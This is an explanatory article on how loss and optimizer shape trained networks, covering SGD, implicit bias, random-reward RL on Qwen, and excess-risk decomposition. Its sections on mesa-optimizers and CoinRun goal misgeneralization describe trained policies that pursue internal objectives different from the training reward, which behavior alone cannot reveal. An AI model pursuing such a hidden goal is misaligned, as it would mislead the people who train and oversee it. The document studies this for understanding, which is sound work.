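# Search and objective in training and in the trained policy

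## Two levels at which search and objective can be separate

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters using a loss, which measures how badly the network does at some task, and an optimizer, which changes the parameters to reduce the loss. When training ends, developers fix the parameters and put the network to use. It then turns inputs into outputs without the loss or the optimizer.

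Search and objective can appear at two levels, in the process that trains a network and in the computation the trained network carries out. The trained network may choose an output by trying out options internally and comparing them by some criterion, as a chess program compares moves. It may instead respond to each input in a way fixed by training, without any such search. A fact about search or objective at one level therefore need not hold at the other.

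### Training

The *Introduction* to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares parameters to knobs on a flexible program, and the learning algorithm to a second program that uses data to find good settings for them. It lists the objective function and the algorithm as separate components of a machine learning problem, along with the data and the model. The objective function measures how well the model does, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve that measure.

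Take a task in which the network should predict an output y from an input x. Write w for all the parameters together and h(x; w) for the network's prediction. A loss ℓ turns the prediction and the correct output into a number, for example the squared difference between them, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Developers would like the loss to be low on average over all the cases the network might meet. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write this average, the expected loss or expected risk, as

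$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x; w), y)],$$

where the expectation runs over the probability distribution that generates the cases. Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can compute R. What developers have is a sample of n cases. Write f_i(w) for the loss on case i when the parameters are w. Developers minimize the average of these n losses:

$$R_n(w) = \frac{f_1(w) + f_2(w) + \dots + f_n(w)}{n}.$$

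This is the sample loss, or empirical risk, which the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe as a proxy for the expected loss. The sample loss can be low while the expected loss is high. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal give the example of a function that achieves the lowest possible sample loss by memorizing every case in the sample, but answers arbitrarily on all others.

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss rises when that parameter goes up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the slopes again. With a large sample it would be expensive to go through all n cases before every move, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, picks a case i at random (or a small batch of cases) and takes the step

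$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla f_i(w_k).$$

Here ∇f_i is the gradient of the loss on case i, and α_k is a positive number called the step size or learning rate. The function f_i gives the score, and the rest of the line is a rule for moving, which repeatedly subtracts the gradient scaled by α_k. In *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, Weissmann (2026) writes the general descent method as an algorithm whose inputs include the objective function and a starting point, so the same algorithm can take a different objective. The algorithm can also change while the objective stays the same. For example, multiplying the gradient by a positive definite matrix before subtracting can change the direction of the step, but a short enough step still lowers the same loss unless the gradient is already zero.

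In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, rather than a list of correct outputs. The agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the return as the sum of rewards from some point onward, often with later rewards discounted, and an episode as one run that ends in a terminal state. The training objective is the expected return, which training algorithms estimate from the agent's episodes. In the methods closest to ordinary gradient descent, the optimizer increases this quantity. Since maximizing a function is the same as minimizing its negative, reward and loss play the same part. By extension, any trained network, including an image classifier or a language model, counts as a policy when viewed as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

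In Murphy's general diagram of an agent, the policy picks actions at every step, while a separate learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters on a slower time scale.

### The finished network

Running a trained network is a fixed calculation. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds more parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The correct output y is absent, so the training loss can't be computed, and no step changes w. Developers can resume training later, so that the two levels alternate in time, but the calculation stays fixed between updates.

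Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that after training, the network's output "no longer depends on the base objective", their term for the loss or reward used in training. The objective had its effect during training, when it helped to select these parameters over others. They compare this to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would, although the cap itself does no searching.

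To have a search of its own, a policy must generate or adjust candidates (actions, plans, possible answers) while it runs and keep those that score better. To have an objective of its own, it must represent the criterion behind those scores somewhere inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does both a mesa-optimizer. They insist that whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, which input-output behavior alone does not settle. A policy can do very well by a criterion that it does not represent anywhere, as the bottle cap does.

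Search at this level is familiar. The chess and Go systems that Hubinger and colleagues discuss run a hand-written tree search over possible moves each time they play, guided by learned heuristics. The harder case is a network that nobody designed to search but that may have learned to do so in training.

Standard vocabulary does little to distinguish the two levels. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions and adds a few lines later that "a reward signal defines the goal of the agent." Murphy introduces the reward as something "the agent uses to measure the value" of an action, but a few pages later describes it as sent by the environment, not the agent. These phrases are harmless when used to specify a learning problem, since the "goal" is simply what training is supposed to achieve. Read as descriptions of the trained policy,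 they imply that the network contains the reward function and uses it. That may be true of a particular network, but the definition of the learning problem gives no evidence for it.

### Five cells and a coin

A toy example of the difference has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place. In every training episode, a coin lies in cell 5. Reaching the coin within four steps earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and anything else earns 0. Murphy explains value functions with a similar example, a line of five states with a reward of 1 for entering one end.

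There are sixteen sequences of four moves, and six of them reach the coin: the four that begin with two moves right, and two that lose a step to the left and then make it up. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step therefore earns 6/16, or 0.375, on average. Suppose now that the policy has a single parameter p, the probability of going right, the same in every cell. Its expected return is

$$J(p) = p^2 + 2p^3(1-p).$$

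At p = 0.5 the slope of J is 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient ascent raises p to 0.65 and the expected return from 0.375 to about 0.61. The slope is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so further steps (with p capped at 1) move the policy toward always going right, which gives a return of 1 every time. Here J is the objective, and the search is the rule that adds a tenth of the slope to p. Once p is fixed at 1, the agent walks to the coin without computing J or applying the rule.

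A one-parameter policy can't learn anything more complex than that. A larger network could earn the same reward in other ways. Suppose three training runs use the same reward and optimizer but start from different random parameters, and they produce three different policies.

One is a table whose entry for every cell is "go right." The agent looks up its cell and moves, with no candidates to compare and no criterion for comparing them. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about tabular models in general, saying that a model that learns the output for each input independently will never be a mesa-optimizer.

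Another is the coin planner, which has a small internal model of the row, including where the coin lies. Before it moves, it works out where each of the sixteen sequences would take it. It gives a 1 to those that touch the coin's cell and a 0 to the rest, then carries out the quickest one that scored 1. In training, that means two moves to the right.

The right-end planner works like the coin planner, with the same model and the same sixteen sequences, except that it gives a score of 1 to sequences that touch the rightmost cell. The coin is always in that cell during training, so both planners give every sequence the same score and make the same two moves.

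All three policies earn 1, the maximum reward in this game, so the reward gives no reason to prefer one over another. Training used the same search and objective in all three cases. Only the two planners have a search and an objective of their own, and their objectives differ.

If the coin is placed in cell 1 after training, the coin planner turns left and collects it, while the right-end planner and the table both go right. The two planners now behave differently, but behavior in this row still doesn't distinguish the right-end planner, which pursues the right end by its own internal criterion, from the table, which pursues nothing. Telling those two apart here requires looking at their computation.

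The toy example is based on a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents did much better at going for the coin when as few as 2% of the training levels had it placed at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with the same outcome, and finds that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

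Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that an agent appears from the outside to be optimizing, and they point out that more than one could fit. The agent might, for example, be heading for tall walls that face left, though further tests favored "move right" over "move to the wall." These results are good evidence about what the agents do when the coin moves, but they leave open how the agents work. The agents may resemble the right-end planner, which represents an aim internally and searches for ways to achieve it, or they may be closer to the table, with a well-trained habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. Either kind of agent would run past the coins in the same way.

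Learning theory divides the gap between a trained network and the best possible function exactly into three parts, which are due to the limits of the available functions, the finite sample, and the optimizer. A planner can also fall short by its own criterion, if it checks only half of its sixteen sequences or has a wrong model of the row, and it may seem that this shortfall can be divided in the same way. This raises the questions of which statements about error carry over from training to the trained policy, and which arguments mix the two levels. An argument mixes them if, for example, it goes from "training rewarded the coin" to "the policy has the coin as its goal", or from a large error in training to a wrong goal in the trained network.

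## How separate the loss and the optimizer are in training

In training code, the loss and the optimizer are usually separate parts of the program, so an engineer can replace either one without changing the other, and the program will still run.

Common optimizers differ mainly in what they do to the gradient before they subtract it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, write many of them in a single form:

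$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k P_k g_k.$$

Here g_k is the gradient, or an average of recent gradients, and P_k is a factor that rescales it. Plain gradient descent does not rescale the gradient. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares, so parameters with small gradients can move about as far as parameters with large ones.

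The loss and the optimizer are separate components of training, but this doesn't settle whether anyone can attribute one part of the trained network to the loss and the rest to the optimizer.

### Different networks with the same loss

Suppose a model with two parameters predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training case has input (1, 2) and correct output 5, and the loss is half the squared error. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along that direction and ends at (1, 2). Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so from the same start it moves both parameters by the same amount (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If it converges, it ends at (5/3, 5/3). For a new input (2, 1), the model trained with gradient descent predicts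 4 and the one trained with Adam predicts 5.

This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of an optimizer to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others with the same loss. Here gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, and Adam does not. Optimization error is zero for both because it measures only how far the loss is above its minimum.

Large networks often have many more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so ties like this are common. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. They contrast neural networks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, where they say the optimizer affects only how fast training converges. This holds if the bowl has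 a single lowest point, but the two-parameter loss above is convex and has a whole line of lowest points.

To illustrate their argument, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW (a variant of Adam), and Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one parameter affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimizer separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task. The Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions, even when the networks started from the same parameters. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method. Because the training data also changed from task to task, the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the optimizers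 at equal loss.

*Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to one. The researchers trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility, a measure of how much a price moves, for stocks in the S&P 500 index, using data from 2000 to 2024. They kept the data and evaluation fixed and combined four network architectures with three optimizers: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer method that works on whole matrices of parameters. They trained each of the twelve combinations thirteen times and tested the trained networks on 564,795 observations held out of training.

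The errors were close. For convolutional networks, the average normalized squared error was 0.5747 with Adam, 0.5758 with Muon and 0.5905 with SGD. Only 7 of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve combinations showed a statistically detectable difference, but that doesn't prove the other pairs equal. In direct tests for equivalence, 31 pairs passed at a tolerance of 0.005 and none at 0.001.

Cortesi and colleagues then retrained each architecture with each optimizer from three shared starting points, with the data in the same order, to rule out luck in the starting parameters. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching optimizers moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than rerunning either optimizer alone. The exception was Adam against Muon on the Transformer architecture. Predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors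 differed by less than 0.7% of it. In portfolios built by ranking stocks by forecast volatility, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% with the choice of optimizer, at similar risk-adjusted returns before costs.

Volatility forecasting is likely to produce such ties because much of the variation is noise that no model can predict. Ordinary linear regression, with an error of 0.5751, did about as well as the networks. Cortesi and colleagues point out that in vision and language, changing the optimizer often changes the test error.

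Some optimizer settings may affect little besides training speed. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss, rather than after the same number of steps, differences due to the learning rate largely disappeared. However, the strength of Adam's rescaling still affected the proportions in which updates were spread over the parameters. In an image-classification test, stronger rescaling reduced the loss further on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones.

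An optimizer's advantage can also depend on which parameters are trained. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small networks on a task with three rules for the correct label, one of which applied in only 10% of cases. On those rare cases, networks trained with Muon scored 67.6%, against 55.6% for SGD with momentum. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer parameters connected to irrelevant background inputs at their starting values. With the same rules and frequencies, Muon scored 84.4% and SGD with momentum scored 84.9%.

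### Moving terms between the loss and the optimizer

Cortesi and colleagues also tuned weight decay separately for each combination. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step, and it can belong to either the loss or the optimizer. If developers add λ/2 times the sum of squared parameters to a loss L, they add λw to its gradient. One step of gradient descent becomes

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha\,(\nabla L(w_k) + \lambda w_k) = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,w_k - \alpha \nabla L(w_k).$$

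Ordinary gradient descent on a loss with an L2 penalty is the same calculation as using the original loss with a different optimizer, one that shrinks the parameters before each step. With Adam the two versions differ, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the gradient of the original loss. AdamW keeps the shrinkage separate from this rescaling.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty on squared parameters, though not an identical one. In linear regression with half the average squared error as the loss, the loss is a quadratic bowl around the best-fitting parameters (assume there is only one best fit). Consider one of the bowl's main directions, in which the loss has curvature s. If training starts at zero, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the best fit by 1 − αs. After t steps, the parameters have covered this fraction of the distance:

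$$1 - (1 - \alpha s)^t.$$

Adding the squared-parameter penalty and training to the end covers a fraction s/(s + λ) instead. Both fractions are close to 1 in steep directions and close to 0 in shallow ones. Setting λ to 1/(αt) brings them near each other, so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. For example, with a step size of 0.01, 100 steps and λ = 1:

| Curvature s | Fraction covered, stopping after 100 steps | Fraction covered, training to the end with the penalty |
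|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

No single λ matches all three rows exactly, but the number of steps and the penalty produce much the same pattern, even though the first seems to belong to the search and the second to the objective.

The step size itself can also be rewritten as a term in the loss. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow a smooth path called gradient flow, on which the direction of travel always matches the current gradient. A real step uses the gradient at its starting point all the way along, so it leaves this path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that steps of size h stay closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss:

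$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{h}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert^2.$$

The added term is a penalty on steepness, since ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes.

The proof compares the two movements. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Over a time h, gradient flow on L changes the parameters by

$$-h\nabla L + \frac{h^2}{2} H \nabla L$$

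plus smaller terms. A gradient descent step changes them by −h∇L alone. Now, the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the added penalty contributes (h/2)H∇L to the gradient of the modified loss. Over a time h, this moves the parameters by −(h²/2)H∇L, which cancels the discrepancy. What remains is of order h³, rather than h².

For L = w²/2 and step size h = 0.1, the gradient is w, so one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow on L over time h multiplies w by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9048. The modified loss is w²/2 + 0.025w², with gradient 1.05w, and its flow over the same time multiplies w by e^(−0.105), or about 0.9003. The difference from gradient descent's factor of 0.9 falls from 0.0048 to 0.0003.

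All three paths in this example lead to w = 0. The difference matters more when the loss has many minima. Barrett and Dherin also study a model that predicts abx from an input x, with parameters a and b. Any pair with the right product fits a single training case perfectly. From the same starting point, larger steps led to a solution with a smaller a² + b². Step size therefore affected which solution training reached as well as how fast, which is a reason to be cautious about the matched-loss comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

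Developers can also produce this preference through the loss. Barrett and Dherin added the steepness penalty to the loss explicitly, at a strength they chose, and found that it improved an image classifier's test accuracy. But Pascanu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an explicit penalty that didn't use gradients could not easily reproduce the optimizer's effect.

The theorem covers gradient descent on the full sample with moderate step sizes. Wherever L reaches its global minimum, its gradient is zero and so is the penalty, so the modified loss has the same global minima as L. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss for gradient descent, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies this kind of analysis to Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp.

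The penalty also exists only relative to a baseline. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that full-sample gradient descent is identical to the plain step −h∇L, because that is the step it takes. The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. Whether gradient descent is implicitly biased toward shallow slopes therefore depends on which baseline one treats as neutral.

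### Training on random rewards

In reinforcement learning, the update rule can shape behavior even when the reward contains no information about the task. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba. In normal training, the model answers math problems, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The researchers replaced this check with a coin flip and kept the other training details the same. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards.

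The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo models with random and other uninformative rewards, performance generally stayed flat or got worse.

Even the success with Qwen needs an explanation, because random rewards should cancel out. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When a coin flip decides each reward, every answer's advantage is zero on average, whether the answer is right or wrong.

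*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward programs, describes a theory of how random mistakes by the checker affect learning. In this theory, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. If the checker decides by flipping a fair coin, both rates are 0.5 and the multiplier is zero, so the theory predicts drift without consistent learning.

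Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gains: clipping, contamination and model strength.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, so it sets limits on how much the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can change, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Beyond a limit, GRPO ignores pushes that would move the probability further out but keeps those that would bring it back. With random rewards, the average push is therefore downward for probabilities above the upper limit and upward for those below the lower limit.

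Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. The upper limit on its new probability would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction can apply. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. After training on random rewards, over 90% contained code. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they no longer saw a robust gain from random rewards, though individual runs could still improve or decline by chance.

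Clipping is hard to assign to either the loss or the optimizer. In the code it is part of the function that the optimizer minimizes, yet Shao and colleagues call the apparent signal "an artifact of the optimization algorithm's bias."

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced any problem exactly. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. On these, training with correct rewards steadily improved performance, while training with random rewards was unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that training with spurious rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers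 instead of reasoning.

This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers, so memorization and clipping are at least partly compatible explanations.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rejects the clipping explanation. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and performance often improved with clipping turned off. The paper also calculates that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments because it compares only sizes. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in random directions and can largely cancel out over many updates, while a small but consistent bias could build up.

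Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. In a group of G answers of which c are right, they define damage as the credit that the right answers would get from a correct checker minus the credit they get from the coin. On average, this is

$$\frac{c\,(G - c)}{G}.$$

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the same formula also gives the total credit from a correct checker. The average damage cancels that credit exactly, so the right answers get no net credit, however strong the model is.

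Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen family, in a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. A smaller Qwen math model did not improve in the same way, so whether the gains transfer does not depend only on the model family. These results do not rule out contamination, because the researchers report signs of it in both the original Llama model and the stronger model.

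Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of the three explanations is sufficient. They found gains from random rewards on newly generated math problems, including with some versions of OLMo-2, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation there. They also trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training phase and one from slightly later, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. Differences in the sampled answers cannot explain these gaps between the versions, so the starting parameters must matter in some other way.

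The wording of the questions mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the text of the math problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that training can draw out abilities the model already has, and that the starting model and the prompt determine which ones. The best run is a poor guide to the typical result, though. In the experiment with stored answers, one run gained 66.5 points while its group averaged 4.5.

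The cause of the gains is still disputed. Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs are evidence that the gains do not require clipping, and the results on new problems suggest that they do not always require memorized answers. In all of these accounts, the coin flips gave no information about which answers were right, so whatever made the improvement possible came from elsewhere in the setup, including the starting parameters, the prompts and the update rule.

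### Dividing the result

These experiments depend on the separation between loss and optimizer that they test. Cortesi and colleagues could change the optimizer while keeping the data and evaluation fixed, and Shao and colleagues could replace the reward while keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. But the separation of these components in training doesn't provide a way to attribute some parts of the trained network to the loss and others to the optimizer.

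In the linear regression example, training to the end without a penalty covers the full distance to the best fit in the direction with curvature 1. The penalty alone reduces this to 0.500 of the distance, and stopping after 100 steps alone reduces it to 0.634. Using both gives 0.434, a total reduction of 0.566. If a developer adds the penalty first, it accounts for 0.500 of the reduction and early stopping for the other 0.066. If early stopping comes first, it accounts for 0.366 and the penalty for 0.200. The final parameters are the same in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer either way of dividing the credit.

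## Approximation, estimation and optimization error in training

Learning theory divides a trained network's excess risk, rather than its parameters, into approximation, estimation and optimization error. Excess risk is the network's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any function could reach, and it is easier to split than the parameters because it is a single number. This standard split comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007).

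### Four functions and three gaps

With R(f) for the expected loss of a function f and R_n(f) for its sample loss, the split uses four functions:

- f*, the best function: the one with the lowest expected loss of all.
- f_F, the best in the class: the one with the lowest expected loss among the functions the network can represent. This set of functions is the class F.
- f_n, the sample minimizer: the function in F with the lowest sample loss.
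- f̃, the returned function: the one the optimizer actually delivers.

The excess risk is R(f̃) − R(f*). Subtracting R(f_F) and R(f_n) and adding them back changes nothing, so

$$R(\tilde f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

Bottou and Bousquet then average each term over random draws of the training sample.

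Approximation error comes from the limits of the space searched, so more data or a better optimizer can't reduce it. Estimation error comes from using an imperfect objective, the sample loss, and would remain even if the search were perfect. Optimization error comes from imperfect search.

A larger class usually has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, shows this with an artificial problem in which the true probabilities are known. Points fall evenly over a square. Those below the diagonal are orange with probability 0.9 and those above it with probability 0.1, and the rest are blue, so even the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time. The classes are decision trees, which cut the square with questions about one coordinate at a time. Deeper trees can ask more questions in a row and follow the diagonal more closely.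 With 1,024 training points, the results were:

| Maximum depth | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimization error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

Depth 4 did best here. With 8,192 points, the combined estimation and optimization error at depth 8 fell to 0.019. Rosenberg reports only the sum of these two errors because separating them would require finding the tree with the lowest possible sample loss, which is hard.

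### A line fitted to a curve

A smaller example allows all three terms to be calculated. The inputs 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely and the correct output is y = x². The class contains only the lines y = wx, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is therefore

$$R(w) = \frac{0 + (w-1)^2 + (2w-4)^2}{3} = \frac{5w^2 - 18w + 17}{3}.$$

The best function is x², with a loss of 0. The best line has w = 1.8 and an expected loss of 0.267, so the approximation error is 0.267.

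Suppose the only training point is (2, 4). The sample loss is (2w − 4)², which is zero at w = 2. The expected loss there is 0.333, so the estimation error is 0.067. Gradient descent from w = 0 moves toward 2, and the optimization error depends on where it stops. With a step size of 0.01, it is near w = 1 after 8 steps and near w = 1.8 after 28.

| Stopping point | Sample loss | Expected loss | Optimization error |
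|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 4 | 1.333 | +1.000 |
| w = 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.267 | −0.067 |
| w = 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

At w = 1.8 the optimization error is negative and cancels the estimation error. The search has not finished, but it has already reached the best line in the class. The optimization error is negative at any stopping point between 1.6 and 2, because the expected loss there is lower than at the sample minimizer. Rosenberg notes that optimization error can be negative, although the corresponding gap in sample loss can't be.

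The three terms therefore add up to the excess risk, but they are not shares of it. Running the optimizer for longer from w = 1.8 would reduce the sample loss but make the network worse.

### Why a poor optimizer can learn best

Bottou and Bousquet introduced the optimization term to study learning when training examples or computing time are limited. If examples run out first, developers can keep optimizing until the optimization error is negligible, which leaves the familiar trade-off between approximation and estimation. If time runs out first, minimizing the sample loss more exactly leaves less time for processing further examples.

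Their analysis keeps the class fixed and uses an upper bound on the excess risk. Let d be the number of parameters, and let ρ be how far the returned function's sample loss may lie above the minimum. Up to a constant factor, the excess risk is at most

$$\text{approximation error} + \left(\frac{d}{n}\log\frac{n}{d}\right)^{\alpha} + \rho.$$

The exponent α, which lies between 1/2 and 1, describes how fast the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. Making ρ much smaller than the estimation error gains little, so Bottou and Bousquet set both to about ε and calculate how long each optimizer takes to reach that level.

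The times also depend on κ, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature around the sample minimizer, and on ν, which reflects the noise in gradients from single examples. Leaving out constant factors, their table gives these rates for the two simplest methods:

| | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one step | nd | d |
| Steps to come within ρ of the lowest sample loss | κ log(1/ρ) | νκ²/ρ |
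| Time to come within ρ of the lowest sample loss | ndκ log(1/ρ) | dνκ²/ρ |
| Time to bring the excess risk within about ε of the approximation error | d²κ log²(1/ε) / ε^(1/α) | dνκ²/ε |

SGD is a poor optimizer. Reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the number of steps gradient descent needs, but multiplies the number SGD needs by 100.

The last row reverses the ranking. To reach a smaller ε, gradient descent needs a larger sample, and each of its steps goes through the whole sample. SGD uses one example per step, so its time doesn't depend on n. If α is 1/2, making ε ten times smaller takes gradient descent more than 100 times as long but SGD only ten times as long. If α is 1, the two times differ in their dependence on ε only by logarithmic factors, which favor SGD.

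Bottou and Bousquet also consider versions of both methods that rescale each step using the curvature at the minimum, which they assume the optimizer knows in advance. Rescaling greatly reduces the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a given ρ. For both methods, it removes the training time's dependence on κ but barely changes how that time grows as ε shrinks. It also makes each SGD step require more computation.

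These results compare upper bounds for very large problems, in models that are linear in their parameters and have convex losses. They don't prove that SGD is always faster, and its time grows with κ², while gradient descent's grows with κ. But they do explain how a worse search can give a better network. The time it saves can be used to improve the objective, by making the sample loss track the expected loss more closely.

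### When many networks minimize the sample loss

Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that f*, f_F and f_n are each unique. The assumption matters only for f_n, because functions tied for f* or f_F have the same expected loss, while functions tied for f_n have the same sample loss but can have very different expected losses. Ties for f_n are common in large networks.

The split between estimation and optimization error can be ambiguous when several functions minimize the sample loss. In the line example, if the single training point is (0, 0) instead of (2, 4), every line y = wx passes through it, so every w has a sample loss of zero. Gradient descent from w = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero, and the expected loss at that point is 5.667. The approximation error is still 0.267, which leaves 5.4 to divide between estimation and optimization. All of it is estimation error if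 f_n is the line with w = 0, and all of it is optimization error if f_n is the line with w = 1.8, which fits the sample equally well. The data, the network and the training run provide no basis for choosing between them.

Researchers commonly count any network that reaches the lowest sample loss as fully optimized. The effects of implicit bias then count as estimation error, even though the optimizer produced them.

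Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the theory, avoid the problem by measuring optimization error on the sample loss. They define it as the returned network's sample loss minus the lowest sample loss in the class. That lowest value is a definite number however many networks reach it, and the difference is never negative. Write Δ for the largest gap between expected and sample loss over all functions in the class. For any function g in the class,

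$$R(\tilde f) - R(f^*) = [R(\tilde f) - R_n(\tilde f)] + [R_n(\tilde f) - R_n(g)] + [R_n(g) - R(g)] + [R(g) - R(f^*)].$$

The brackets that compare expected with sample loss are each at most Δ. The gap between the sample losses of f̃ and g is at most the new optimization error, and choosing the best g reduces the last bracket to the approximation error. This gives

$$\text{excess risk} \le \text{approximation error} + 2\Delta + \text{optimization error on the sample}.$$

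The drawback is that the exact sum becomes an upper bound, often a loose one. In the line example with the training point (0, 0), if w must lie between 0 and 3, then Δ is 5.667 and the bound is 0.267 + 11.333 + 0 = 11.6, about twice the true excess risk. Δ also depends on the worst function in the class, so the bound is the same whichever of the tied lines the optimizer returns.
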